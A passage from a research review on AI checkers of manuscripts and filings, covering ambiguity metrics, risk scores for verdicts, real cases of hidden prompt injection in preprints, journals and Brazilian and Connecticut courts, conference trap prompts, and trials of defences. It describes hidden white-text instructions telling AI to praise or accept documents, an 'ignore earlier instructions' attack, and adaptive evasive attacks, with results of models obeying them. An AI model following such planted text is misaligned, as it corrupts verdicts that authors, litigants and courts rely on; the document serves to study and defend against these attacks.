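The second question is there because a policy may do neither. A rule that students cannot use AI for homework does not clearly permit or prohibit a student using AI to quiz herself. A rater who answers no to both questions gets an *x* of 0.5. If *x̄* is the average over all raters, the disagreement on that case is

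*d* = 4*x̄*(1 − *x̄*)

The value of *d* is 0 when all raters are sure of the same answer, 0.36 when nine of ten say the policy permits the case and one says it prohibits it, and 1 when their answers average to an even split. The policy's score is the average of *d* over all the cases.

The score also separates into uncertainty within each rater and differences between raters. If ten raters all find that the policy neither permits nor prohibits a case, *d* is 1, entirely from uncertainty within raters. If five are sure the policy permits it and five are sure it doesn't, *d* is again 1, but entirely from differences between raters. For a journal's criteria, the first result suggests adding a sentence about that kind of case, while the second means that someone has to choose between two readings.

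Collecting enough human judgements is expensive, so Dong and colleagues also built an automated version. GPT-5 wrote difficult cases and descriptions of people with opposing interests, such as a university administrator and a student activist. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the questions in the role of each person. To test this version, the team wrote 20 university speech policies of varying clarity and paraphrased 20 real campus controversies as cases. A politically balanced sample of American adults judged them, with 30 raters for each policy.

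The automated scores had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the human scores. Asking a model directly to rate each policy's ambiguity from 1 to 7 gave only a weak correlation. A second prompt, which told the model to imagine scenarios and consider how people might disagree about them, also did poorly. Working through specific cases and raters seems to matter more than telling a model to consider them.

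The evidence for the automated version is still limited. The published confidence interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of raters but not from the choice of policies. With only 20 policies, a standard approximation gives a range of roughly 0.05 to 0.76 for a correlation of 0.48.

Dong and colleagues also built a set of 20 policies, modelled on the 1999 Australian referendum on becoming a republic, to separate how ambiguous a policy sounds from how much people disagree about it. DELTA ranked the ten policies designed to produce consensus as the ten least ambiguous. Both kinds of direct rating put the policies in nearly the reverse order. The comparison was somewhat uneven because DELTA used cases and raters the team had designed to bring out the disagreement, whereas the direct ratings used only the policy's text. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they built the test to expose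 the weaknesses of direct ratings, and that someone could probably build one that DELTA would fail.

Direct ratings designed for a particular field can still be useful. Dong and colleagues cite Hall and Paschal (2026), in which a model scored prediction-market contracts against a purpose-built list of clarity criteria. The scores predicted which contracts would end in dispute with an accuracy of about 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

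A DELTA score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other policies tested on the same cases with the same raters. A journal could therefore test two drafts of a criterion on past manuscripts, with its own reviewers as raters, and use the scores to choose between them. It could not use the scores to certify that either draft is clear enough.

### Which verdicts to check

Even a well-tested criterion won't settle every manuscript, and an editor needs to know which ones it leaves unsettled. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, October 2026) estimates the reliability of each verdict separately, without needing the correct answers. In its experiments, several models chose between two options by majority vote.

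The method fits a statistical model to the judges' confidence. Let *p* be the probability that a judge gives to the first option. On the log-odds scale,

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *aq* + *b* + *δ* + *κ* + noise

Here *q* is the panel's shared preference on the item, *a* is how strongly this judge responds to that preference, and *b* is the judge's general lean towards one side. The other two terms apply when the researchers change the conditions, for instance by swapping the order of the options or using a stricter rubric. *δ* is the shift shared by the whole panel, and *κ* is this judge's departure from that shift. To predict a judge's confidence on an item, Ba and colleagues estimate *q* from the other judges only.

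They derive three warning signs from the model. The predicted preference may be close to even, a judge's confidence may be low or may clash with what the other judges' answers predict, or the preference may shift when the conditions change. They convert each sign to a percentile among comparable items, *z*, and combine the three:

risk = 1 − [(1 − *z*₁)(1 − *z*₂)(1 − *z*₃)]^(1/3)

One extreme percentile is enough to produce a high risk score. In one comparison, all the judges chose the same answer, but the human label was for the other one. The verdict was average on the first two signs of doubt and at the very top on the third, so its risk score was 0.967.

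The table shows how often the majority was wrong in five benchmarks. The last column follows from the other two.

| Benchmark | All verdicts | Half with the lowest risk | Half with the highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (preferences) | 34.3% | 19.5% | 49% |
| HaluEval (invented facts) | 19.4% | 7.9% | 31% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | 23.0% | 6.2% | 40% |
| LLMBar (following instructions) | 37.1% | 23.8% | 50% |
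| LLMEval² (mixed) | 21.0% | 16.0% | 26% |

On Chatbot Arena and LLMBar, the panel was about as accurate as random guessing on the half of cases with higher risk scores. The correct answers in Chatbot Arena are people's preferences, so many of these "errors" may be comparisons in which either choice was defensible. The risk score can't distinguish such cases from real mistakes. This hardly matters for deciding which verdicts a person should review, but an editor who treats every high-risk verdict as a malfunction will misunderstand some of them.

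The new score was modestly better than simpler methods. Averaged over the benchmarks, it left 14.7% errors in the safer half, compared with 17.4% when using only the uncertainty in the panel's average confidence. It was also better at finding errors when at least 80% of the judges agreed, cases that a count of votes misses. The results for LLMBar and LLMEval² are less certain because they have only 83 and 40 test items.

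Ba and colleagues warn that a low risk score does not guarantee a correct verdict, because all the judges may share a bias. A hidden instruction that swayed every judge under every condition would also produce a low risk score, because the verdict would be confident, stable and unanimous. The method needs the probabilities behind each verdict, which some commercial services don't supply. The experiments did not test pass-or-fail verdicts on long documents.

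### The value judgement inside a verdict

Gur-Arieh and colleagues object to what they call *ambiguity collapse*, which better accuracy would not fix. It happens when a model applies only one of a term's several legitimate readings, bypassing the people who would normally argue about its meaning.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that words such as "novel" or "strong" in the criteria have several defensible readings, and that choosing between them depends on what one values. A model that must return a verdict has to adopt one reading, at least implicitly. The verdict then seems to follow from the criteria alone, so the person who receives it may not realise there was a choice and has no reason to dispute it. Their term for this is "normative smuggling". For example, a hiring manager who asks for the most qualified candidate may get a name chosen for productivity when the team needed someone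 who works well with others.

A detailed rubric can still allow more than one defensible verdict. OpenAI's published rubric for detecting political bias in ChatGPT's answers relies on terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage", which people with different politics understand differently. Even precise definitions leave borderline cases. Iowa law prohibited school library books that depict "sex acts", and in 2023 one district used ChatGPT to find them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that the Bible is a classic borderline case under such a rule, and that a yes-or-no answer conceals this.

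People also routinely settle ambiguous terms, often without explaining their choice. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reply that a model applies its reading to far more cases, that people tend to treat its answer as final, and that institutions usually have procedures for challenging a human decision. The last point is the strongest, but it depends on how an institution uses the checker, since a journal that allows appeals against a reviewer can also allow them against a checker.

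Gur-Arieh et al. also disagree with researchers who treat agreement between models as the goal. He et al. (2026) had a panel of models apply the written principles that Anthropic uses to train its models. The panel disagreed about what counts as humanity's benefit in 85% of scenarios. He et al. saw this mainly as inconsistency, to be reduced by refining the rules or constraining how models interpret them. Gur-Arieh et al. think it reflects real moral disagreement, and that unanimity could be worse because it would hide the choice. If they are right, a checker's high agreement with other checkers is no evidence that it reads a contested criterion correctly.

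The paper is a conceptual argument supported by examples. It does not measure how often a model's reading differs from the one its users would have chosen, or how often the difference changes a decision.

### The case for a single answer

Institutions have to decide even when more than one verdict is defensible. A journal must either publish a paper or reject it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss an American case in which a court had to rule on whether an insurance policy that covered landscaping also covered a trampoline set into the ground. They accept that models often have to choose one reading to be useful, and object only when the choice causes one of the harms they describe.

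Consistency also has value in itself. Two authors with equally good manuscripts should get the same result, and open-ended criteria make it easier to favour friends. For similar reasons, as Dong and colleagues explain, American courts can strike down a criminal statute as unconstitutionally vague. People should not have to guess what a law means, and vague rules leave officials more room to enforce them selectively. Supporters of using language models to interpret legal texts also argue that the models would limit judges' discretion.

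Dong and colleagues found little evidence for Gur-Arieh and colleagues' argument that vague wording can hold together a coalition whose members want different things. In four online consultations in Taiwan and Austria, more ambiguous proposals did not win more support across opposing groups. In a British experiment with AI-written compromise statements, the more ambiguous ones attracted less strong agreement and barely changed the views of people who disagreed. These results are correlational, and public consultations differ from treaty negotiations, but they are a reason to doubt that vague criteria prevent conflict among reviewers.

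The reply justifies reaching a single decision and deciding similar cases alike, but not leaving the choice of standard to the checker. A checker that fails every borderline manuscript is consistent, but it may be enforcing a rule that nobody at the journal chose. The editors could choose the rule themselves by stating in the criteria what should happen when both verdicts are reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues likewise advise specifying a task fully, for purely statistical reasons.

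For cases that the criteria still don't settle, Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a procedure from content moderation in which a model judges each case against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the case goes back to the people who wrote the policy. This keeps a person responsible for the difficult decisions and shows where the wording needs work. But the procedure only finds cases where the model's verdict changes with the wording. If the model interprets "novel" the same way in every paraphrase, the verdicts will agree, and the policy writers won't learn that there was another reading.

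## Reports of hidden instructions in journals, conferences and courts

In the experiments on hidden instructions, researchers altered the documents. Authors, lawyers and litigants have also hidden instructions in real documents, and reporters, readers and court staff have found some of them. These cases show that people try to sway checkers this way, but none establishes that a hidden instruction changed a verdict. Two conferences have also hidden harmless instructions in submitted papers to find out which of their reviewers were letting a model write their reviews.

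### The preprints of July 2025

In July 2025, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported hidden instructions in 17 preprints, which are papers posted online before or during peer review. The security writer Schneier quotes the main findings in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*. Most of the preprints were in computer science, and their lead authors came from 14 institutions, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea, Peking University and Columbia University. The instructions were one to three sentences long, in white or very small type. Some were only requests for a positive review, while one specified which qualities the model should praise.

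Some researchers have suggested that such text could have an innocent use in exposing reviewers who rely on AI without permission. Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026), an automated news summary, relays a reply by Zhicheng Lin, who examined 18 such manuscripts. Lin argued that instructions that consistently ask for praise look more like an attempt to influence the review than a trap. This is persuasive, because a trap needs only a harmless mark, such as an odd phrase that the model will repeat. A glowing review would also be poor evidence of AI use, since people write those too.

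### Court filings in Brazil

Brazilian courts use language models to help process cases, so a hidden instruction in a filing could reach one. On 12 May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, in the state of Pará, fined two lawyers for white text in a worker's claim. The text instructed any AI system to contest the claim only superficially and to leave the supporting documents unchallenged, so it was aimed mainly at software that the opposing side might use to draft a defence. Sagin, in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, an article for the Mato Grosso bar association, calls the ruling the first public precedent of its kind in Brazil.

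The defendant never filed a defence, so the instruction had nothing to influence. The court still held that the offence was complete once the lawyers filed the document. It fined them about R$84,250, 10% of the claim's value, and notified the bar. Sagin says the judge found the text, but Kumar and Kumar (2026), in *When the Filing Talks to the Machine*, say the court's software found it in what appears to be the same case.

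Software certainly helped find the hidden text in a second case, which the Tribunal Regional do Trabalho da 5ª Região, the labour appeal court for the state of Bahia, decided later. A worker's appeal dated 6 May 2026 ended with a hidden instruction to grant all its requests. Galileu, an AI tool that Brazilian labour courts share, flagged the passage as an anomalous command. Staff then copied the text into Word, which revealed the whole sentence, and the court's technology department confirmed the finding.

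The court fined the lawyer 10% of the value of the claim plus R$30,000, and referred the matter to the bar, the federal police and federal prosecutors. The reporting judge wanted to fine the worker as well, but two colleagues outvoted her because the worker had played no part in the deception. The judges disregarded the hidden instruction, decided the appeal on the evidence, and granted part of it, including overtime pay. A favourable decision is therefore not evidence that a hidden instruction worked, because the party may have won for unrelated reasons.

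In June 2026, the bar in the state of Rondônia suspended a lawyer under investigation for hidden commands in a petition, according to the local news site Rondônia Dinâmica (2026). The bar acted on its own initiative, before it received formal notice from the court.

The same month, the Conselho Nacional de Justiça, which oversees the administration of Brazil's courts, sent them advice on the problem. Its *Nota Técnica N. 2635739* (2026) recommends that software separate the text a reader can normally see from text that is tiny, white, covered or off the page. Only the visible text should go into the model's main input. The software should save the rest with its page number and the reason for separating it, so that a person can review it. Deleting the hidden text silently could destroy evidence of an attempt to manipulate the court.

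The council also warns against relying on a filter that checks the model's replies. Such a filter can block a leaked password, but it can miss a summary that a hidden instruction has distorted, because the summary can still look impartial. Human review can fail too, becoming a formality in a busy court unless the reviewer sees the suspicious passages and the source of each statement.

### The Connecticut case

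*AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) describes a decision issued by a judge in Connecticut on 6 August 2026 as apparently the first American decision to sanction prompt injection aimed at a court. The plaintiff, Matthew Elliott, had no lawyer and was suing the New York Bariatric Group over alleged privacy violations and discrimination. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Elliott used tiny white text in a motion filed in late July to tell any AI model that read it to agree with the filing.

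Someone found the hidden text by noticing an unusual amount of white space, without using detection software. Koebler says this was someone working for the court, while Bush and Gray say it was Judge Walter Spader, who was reading the documents on paper.

After the court ordered Elliott to explain, later filings contained more hidden messages, including a joke and a link to a video. Elliott described the original instruction as an audit of whether the court was reading the filings, and the later messages as a joke. Spader did not find this credible. The audit defence has the same weakness as the innocent explanation for the preprints, since an audit would not have required asking for a favourable answer.

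Connecticut had adopted a rule on AI in court filings only weeks earlier. It requires people to verify what an AI tool writes for them, but does not mention instructions planted for someone else's tool. Spader relied instead on the duty to be candid with the court and on the court's inherent authority over its own proceedings. Spader compared the hidden text to a private message to the judge, which the other side cannot see or answer. Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*, quotes the decision at length.

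The instruction had no effect on any ruling. Spader wrote that the court does not use AI to review filings, and according to Kumar and Kumar, he had decided the motion from a printed copy. Like the court in Parauapebas, he treated the attempt itself as the offence. Elliott must now file on paper instead of electronically. That sanction fits the misconduct well, because white text is invisible in print. Elliott can still continue the lawsuit.

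### A retraction and a hidden line in a figure

In October 2026, the Taylor & Francis journal *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* published an article by five researchers at Northeast Forestry University in China. Jones (2026) reports in *More AI Prompts Found in Journal Papers* that the article contained instructions to write a positive review and leave out anything negative. Zeynep Arsel, a marketing professor at Concordia University in Montreal, drew attention to the article on LinkedIn, and the publisher began investigating.

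Taylor & Francis had retracted the article by 19 November. The publisher found that the article had breached its editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026). Tomorrow's Publisher, citing Retraction Watch, reports that the authors confirmed inserting the instruction into a revised version. The instruction was in white, one-point type in the data availability statement. If that account is complete, the instruction could have affected only the later stages of review, because the first version did not contain it.

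Arsel blames reviewers who do not read their assigned papers and publishers who leave tasks such as copy-editing to machines. The case better supports the complaint about publishers, because a careful reviewer could easily miss white text in one-point type, while a publisher that prepares every word for publication is much more likely to find it.

Retraction Watch's *Give this paper a good review* (2026) describes another hidden instruction, which Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University in Sweden, found while searching Google Scholar for typical injection phrases out of curiosity. It was inside a figure in a preprint, in tiny type that exactly matched the colour of the graph. The instruction was to write a balanced but ultimately positive review, which an editor would be less likely to question than unqualified praise.

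The journal version does not contain the hidden line, so a search of published articles would have missed it. The two public versions do not show whether the manuscript sent to reviewers contained the line.

Rules on the practice are still developing. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) noted in September that guidelines in South Korea ban hidden prompts and restrict the use of AI. Tomorrow's Publisher cites a study of responses from 194 researchers, reviewers and editors that found existing misconduct rules do not clearly cover manipulation aimed at AI. The retraction and the Connecticut decision show that institutions can punish such manipulation under more general rules.

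### Why incident counts are hard to interpret

The number of known cases depends on how often people look for hidden text and how well they search, as well as on how often authors use it:

reported cases = attempts × share discovered × share of discoveries made public

The 17 affected preprints found by the search behind the Nikkei report are a minimum. Nobody has measured what share of all affected preprints the search found, so the total cannot be estimated from that count. It would be 34 if the search found half of them and 340 if it found one in twenty.

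The known cases are probably among the clumsier ones. Brown's method finds only familiar phrases, and would have missed the planted recommendation in the urology experiment, which contained no command. Better detection can also make the practice seem to be spreading. If more courts start using software that flags hidden commands, they will find more of them even if lawyers hide them no more often.

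Counts also depend on the definition of an incident. The OECD's database of AI incidents and hazards includes the Elliott case, under the title *Plaintiff Sanctioned for Attempted AI Prompt Injection in Connecticut Court* (2026), although the court did not use AI to review the filings. Elliott hid messages in several filings, which could count as one incident or several.

The table sets out how the hidden text came to light in five cases and what is known about its effect.

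| Document | How the text came to light | Effect on a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claim in Parauapebas | The judge or the court's software found it | None, because the defendant filed no defence |
| Appeal in Bahia | The court's AI tool flagged it | None, according to the court, which disregarded it |
| Motion in Connecticut | Someone at the court noticed white space | None, because the court did not review filings with AI |
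| Biomechanics article | An academic noticed it after publication | Unknown |
| Preprint with text in a figure | A scholar searched for typical phrases | Unknown |

To show that a hidden instruction changed a verdict, an investigator would need to know that a model had processed the instruction, what verdict it returned, and what it would have returned without the instruction. A journal rarely has any of this information, and a reviewer who used a model against the rules has little reason to provide it.

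Successful attempts may also be the least likely to be discovered. A reviewer who pastes in a favourable AI review has no particular reason to search the manuscript for hidden text. The lack of confirmed successes is therefore weak evidence that the attempts fail, especially since the same kind of text raised scores and changed recommendations in controlled experiments.

### Hidden instructions from conference organisers

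The organisers of two machine-learning conferences, ICML 2026 and NeurIPS 2026, hid instructions in submitted papers to catch reviewers who gave a paper to a model and submitted its output as their review. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that NeurIPS lets reviewers use chatbots for background research but forbids them to upload papers, because doing so breaches confidentiality. The hidden text tells a model to include certain telltale phrases in its review.

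At ICML, this method identified hundreds of reviewers who had used AI when they were not supposed to, according to Nihar Shah, the conference's scientific integrity chair. The conference discarded their reviews. It also rejected just under 500 papers, about 2% of all submissions, for violations of its policy on AI in reviewing. The rejected papers were presumably the reviewers' own, since reviewers at such conferences often submit papers too.

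These results fill part of the gap left by the case reports, because the organisers knew which instruction each paper contained and could look for its effect in the reviews. In hundreds of cases, hidden text changed a model's output and a reviewer submitted the result without removing the evidence. An author's hidden instruction could affect a review in the same way. However, the organisers' text changed only the wording of reviews, and a model that adds a harmless phrase may still not follow an instruction to raise a score.

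More reviewers may have broken the rules than were caught, because the trap fails if the model ignores the hidden text or the reviewer deletes the resulting phrase. The trap will catch fewer people as models become more resistant to prompt injection.

### How random phrases limit false accusations

A telltale phrase is fair evidence only if an honest reviewer is very unlikely to write it by chance. Rao, Kumar and colleagues, including Shah, developed a method to keep that chance low in *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews* (2025). For each review, the organisers draw a phrase at random from a long list and hide an instruction in the submitted paper telling a language model to use it. They then check whether the review contains that phrase.

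In one version, the model has to open its review with a phrase made of five parts, which have 2, 5, 5, 4 and 6 options:

2 × 5 × 5 × 4 × 6 = 1,200 possible phrases

A person's review can open with only one phrase from the list. The organisers draw the phrase independently of the reviewer, so the chance of a false match is at most 1 in 1,200, even for someone who always opens with a listed phrase. Detectors that judge writing style cannot offer this protection, because they may repeatedly accuse a person whose natural style resembles a model's. They also struggle to distinguish a review that a model wrote from one that it only polished. If a reviewer asks a model to polish a finished review without uploading the paper, the model never receives the hidden instruction.

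A 1 in 1,200 chance of a false match is still too high for a large conference. If 10,000 honest reviews all opened with phrases from the list, about eight would match by chance. Rao and colleagues also tried an invented citation made from one of 9,999 surnames and one of 11 years, which gives 109,989 combinations. This lowers the expected number of false matches in 10,000 honest reviews to at most 0.09.

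Rao and colleagues aim to limit the probability of accusing even one honest reviewer, which statisticians call the family-wise error rate. The standard way to do this, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of tests. To keep the overall risk below 5% across 10,000 reviews, each review could have a false-match probability of at most

0.05 / 10,000 = 1 in 200,000

Under the correction, the organisers could not accuse anyone, even a reviewer whose text contained the exact invented citation, because that citation is not rare enough. The correction is too strict because it treats every review as equally likely to produce a false match, although most people would never open with a citation from the list. Rao and colleagues designed a less strict test that keeps the same kind of guarantee. It produced no false accusations in a trial with more than 10,000 reviews.

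The invented citation appeared in 98.6% of model-written reviews, averaged across models and methods of hiding the instruction. Over 94% of marked reviews kept their mark after another model paraphrased them. The experiments used models such as GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the rates could be lower with the models of late 2026. A careful reviewer could also notice the invented citation and remove it.

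NeurIPS has not disclosed enough for outsiders to check whether it has the same protection. Its organising committee told The Transmitter that discussing the prompts in detail would make them less effective. Shah shared ICML's method with the NeurIPS team, but The Transmitter quotes ordinary phrases, such as "The claims of the paper", that an honest reviewer could easily write. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same prompt in all four papers she was reviewing. If every paper asked for the same phrases, the guarantee from drawing them at random would not apply, though requiring several phrases to appear together would still make a coincidental match less likely.

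### Objections to the traps

The traps have led at least one reviewer to wrongly suspect a paper's authors. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, sometimes converts papers to Word before reviewing them, which makes some hidden text visible. Auer found an instruction in the first of eight assigned NeurIPS papers, assumed that the authors had planted it, and marked the paper for rejection. Auer withdrew the mark only after finding hidden text in a second paper and reading a discussion on Reddit.

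Other reviewers may have made the same mistake without discovering it. The NeurIPS committee says it tells reviewers who notice the hidden text not to penalise the paper. That protects authors only if the reviewer asks, and a reviewer who is confident that the authors cheated may give a low score without asking. Rao and colleagues' statistical guarantee does not cover this error, because it limits only false accusations against reviewers.

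Auer also objects more broadly that a trap that presumes bad faith "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". Atito calls the prompts a poor mechanism that does not address the larger problems of peer review, and thinks people blame reviewers too readily because they are the most visible part of the process. Shah says researchers at ICML expressed overwhelming support because many were tired of colleagues who pasted in AI-generated reviews. Neither the criticism on social media nor Shah's impression measures what most reviewers think.

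The traps also make it harder to police hidden instructions added by authors. When organisers put hidden text in every submission, finding hidden text no longer indicates misconduct, and a filter that looks only for concealed text will flag every paper. The organisers can avoid this by scanning each file before they add their own text. A reviewer who finds a hidden instruction doesn't have the original file for comparison, and has to ask the organisers whether they or the author added it.

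## Trials of warnings, delimiters and separate detection steps

A journal or court that runs its own checker can try to stop attacks before the checker returns a verdict. The simplest protections only change the prompt, and in trials published in 2025 and 2026, most attacks still worked against them. Removing planted text before the checker scores the document worked much better against known attacks, but the detector can miss attacks written to evade it and can flag clean documents by mistake.

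### How each measure should work

With a strict prompt, the developer tells the checker to be critical, so that it already has a low opinion of the paper when it reads a plea for praise. With a warning, the developer tells the checker that the document may contain instructions and that it should ignore them. Both methods require the model to give the developer's words more weight than the author's, even though it receives both in one string of text.

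Delimiters mark where the document begins and ends, and the prompt tells the model to treat everything between them as material to judge. Developers can also repeat the task after the document, because by the end of a twelve-page manuscript the original instructions are thousands of words back, while an instruction hidden on the last page is close by. Neither measure helps much against planted text that reads like part of the manuscript, since a model can treat that text as material to judge, keep to its task and still accept the planted claims.

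In a detection step, a model checks whether the document contains text meant to influence the verdict. The checker can do this in the same reply as the scoring, or a separate call can do it first and delete whatever it finds. A trained filter does a similar job with a much smaller model that has learned from examples to label text as an injection or as harmless. These filters take little compute, but many can process only a few hundred words at a time, so software has to split a manuscript into pieces first.

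Comparing the extracted text with an image of the page can reveal hidden text, regardless of what it says. For example, white text on a white page appears in the extract but not in the image. The comparison can't catch an instruction that is visible on the page.

### Strict prompts and warnings

Choi and colleagues repeated their urology experiment with a prompt that encouraged criticism. When the hidden text was present, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash still recommended acceptance every time. GPT-4o mini almost never did, but its scores still rose significantly, and it recommended only minor revisions to every manuscript, including those with planted flaws.

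On Gemini 2.0 Flash, the hidden text raised the mean score by 2.98 points under the strict prompt and by 2.50 under the neutral one. Choi and colleagues conclude that strictness can make the effect worse, but the attacked papers already scored a perfect 5 under the neutral prompt, so the extra half point must come from lower scores for clean papers. The attacked papers received the same recommendation under both prompts. With rewritten papers, too, a strict prompt lowered scores without reliably reducing the effect of wording.

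Tomazini and colleagues tested a warning on their 180 medical manuscripts. The warning told each chat service to ignore any recommendation inside the manuscript and to report any it found. The services changed 76.8% of their recommendations with the warning and 84.4% without it.

| Model | Reported the hidden text when warned | Changed without the warning | Changed with the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
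| Claude Opus 4 | 98.8% | 57.2% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.1% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.5% | 97.8% | 85.6% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 82.8% | 83.3% |

Without the warning, only Claude Opus 4 mentioned the hidden text, so the warning helped DeepSeek-V3 detect the text but did little to stop it from affecting the model's output.

The warning's effect differed greatly between the two kinds of hidden text, which the totals don't show. It cut the number of changed verdicts from 58 to 31 of 77 when the text asked for acceptance, but only from 550 to 522 of 643 when it asked for rejection. Tomazini and colleagues conclude that a warning does not meaningfully reduce susceptibility, but their data are more encouraging for requests for acceptance, which are the ones an author has a motive to hide.

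One possible reason is that a model penalizes the paper when it detects hidden text. Such a rejection counts as following a hidden instruction to reject, but as resisting a hidden instruction to accept. Claude Opus 4's results fit this explanation. With the warning, it accepted only 3 of the 32 manuscripts it had first rejected, but rejected 67 of the 148 it had first accepted. The warning might also make models harsher towards every paper. The experiment didn't test the warning on manuscripts without hidden text, so it can't separate the two explanations.

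In *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?*, Zhao, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured how much a warning disadvantages clean papers. Their benchmark, PaperGuard, contains 1,136 papers from ICLR and the open-access publisher F1000Research. An attack counts as successful if it raises the overall score by at least one point out of ten. On a sample of 200, a warning lowered the success rate from 72% to 68% for GPT-4o and from 95% to 90% for Gemma 3 27B, but left it at 95% for Qwen3-8B.

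The same warning lowered the scores of clean papers by 2.8 to 4.1 points. If these are totals over the eight aspects that the reviewer marks out of ten, as elsewhere in the study, each aspect lost an average of between a third and half of a point. Four or five percentage points of protection do not justify that loss. None of these trials included a model from 2026, and newer models may respond better to a warning. But the frontier models in the Wharton grading experiments resisted plain instructions without a warning.

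### Delimiters, repetition and rewriting

In the RobustJudge experiments, delimiters and repeated instructions gave a model judging translations no useful protection against attacks. In *PARSE*, Pai (2026) found a small benefit on professional documents. Pai took 122 real texts, including company filings, federal rules and medical abstracts, cut each to at most 500 words, and had a model write a malicious passage for each in the vocabulary of its field. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then carried out a legitimate task with the document.

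| Defence | Attack success rate | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4% | 91.8% |
| Delimiters | 18.9% | 92.6% |
| Task repeated after the document | 18.9% | 91.0% |
| Paraphrasing the document | 24.6% | 82.8% |
| Safety classifier (Llama Guard 4) | 18.9% | 64.8% |
| PARSE | 15.6% | 86.9% |

Delimiters and repetition each prevented about eight attacks out of 122. Neither result is statistically significant once Pai corrects for having tested seven defences, so the benefit is doubtful. Both are still worth using because they have almost no drawbacks.

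Paraphrasing should remove a planted command by rewriting everything around it. In Pai's earlier tests on artificial documents, it cut attack success by 55% to 84%, but on real documents it prevented only one attack and spoiled some legitimate work. The safety classifier stopped attacks no better than delimiters did, and the share of legitimate tasks completed fell by 27 percentage points, apparently because the classifier blocked ordinary professional content.

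PARSE, Pai's own system, scores each sentence for signs of manipulation, rewrites the suspicious ones and checks that the facts are unchanged. It had the lowest attack success rate, but it beat delimiters by only four tasks, and its improvement over no defence was not statistically significant after the correction either. Rewriting is also awkward for a checker, because it would then be judging sentences that the author did not write.

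### Detecting and scoring, together or apart

A detection step should work better than a warning because it produces output that software can act on. *Give a Positive Review Only* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested such a step on 100 randomly chosen ICLR 2025 submissions, after measuring how well the attacks worked without it.

They took four hidden instructions from real manuscripts and placed them in tiny white type at the bottom of the last page. The most effective on DeepSeek-V3 combined an order to ignore earlier instructions with a recommendation to accept, and raised the average rating from 7.06 to 9.86 out of ten. The same text raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings by 1.91 points and GPT-5's by only 0.20. GPT-5's ratings rose more with a recommendation without the order (0.82 points), and most with a long text that imitated reviewing guidelines (1.24 points). The order to ignore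 earlier instructions apparently triggered GPT-5's resistance.

In a second attack, a model rewrote the instruction up to three times in response to the reviews. Ratings reached 10.00 for DeepSeek-V3, 9.84 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.99 for GPT-5, whose average on clean papers was 5.73. The attack ratings count each paper's highest rating from any round, which slightly overstates the attack's effect.

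Zhou and colleagues tested their defences only on DeepSeek-V3. The first version asked the reviewer to look for manipulation and then score the paper in one reply. Later versions used a separate call to look for manipulation, deleted the text it found, and sent the cleaned paper to the reviewer. The last two columns show how many papers, out of 100, had a final rating more than 1.5 points from their own clean rating.

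| Defence and attack | Attacks detected | Average rating (clean: 7.06) | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reply, known attack | 99% | 7.27 | 25 | 17 |
| Separate detector, known attack | 88% | 7.38 | 12 | 0 |
| Separate detector in the role of a reviewer, known attack | 97% | 7.14 | 3 | 0 |
| One reply, adaptive attack | 24% | 8.11 | 30 | 1 |

The first defence lowered the average rating of attacked papers from 10.00 to a level not significantly different from that of clean papers. However, 42 papers received badly wrong ratings: 25 were too high, and 17 were too low because the reviewer overcorrected. In at least 24 of the 25 inflated cases, the model reported the attack but still rated the paper too high, the same failure that DeepSeek-V3 showed in the medical trial.

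Deleting the text before scoring solved both problems. No paper lost more than 1.5 points, which also suggests that chance did not cause the 17 low ratings. The two detectors missed 12 and 3 attacks, and the same numbers of papers had inflated scores. Those misses probably caused almost all the remaining harm, because deleted text can't affect the reviewer's score.

The combined prompt's list of things to look for included phrases copied from the attack itself, so its 99% detection rate partly measures whether a model can find words it was given. The first separate prompt left out several of those phrases, which may explain some of the drop to 88%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to missing context, and adding one sentence that cast the detector as a conference reviewer did raise detection to 97%. They report results only for attacked papers, so the trial does not measure how often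 the detector would delete a legitimate sentence.

For the adaptive attack, the team told a model that the reviewer could detect manipulation and asked it to write an instruction the reviewer would miss. The model had one attempt and no feedback. Even so, the reviewer detected only 24 of 100 attacks.

The stealthier texts were also weaker, since most of the papers that escaped detection gained less than 1.5 points. The number of inflated papers rose only from 25 to 30, so by that count the combined prompt was already failing against the known attack. The adaptive attack mainly showed that the prompt's detection rate depended on familiar wording. Zhou and colleagues did not test the separate detector against the adaptive attack, so the 97% and the 24% are results for different defences. The separate detector looks for much the same phrases and would probably miss many of the same texts.

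### Filters, searches and false alarms

A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a detector that flags every paper never misses an attack. PaperGuard's main detection test used equal numbers of clean papers, papers with attacks the detectors had examples of, and papers with unfamiliar attacks.

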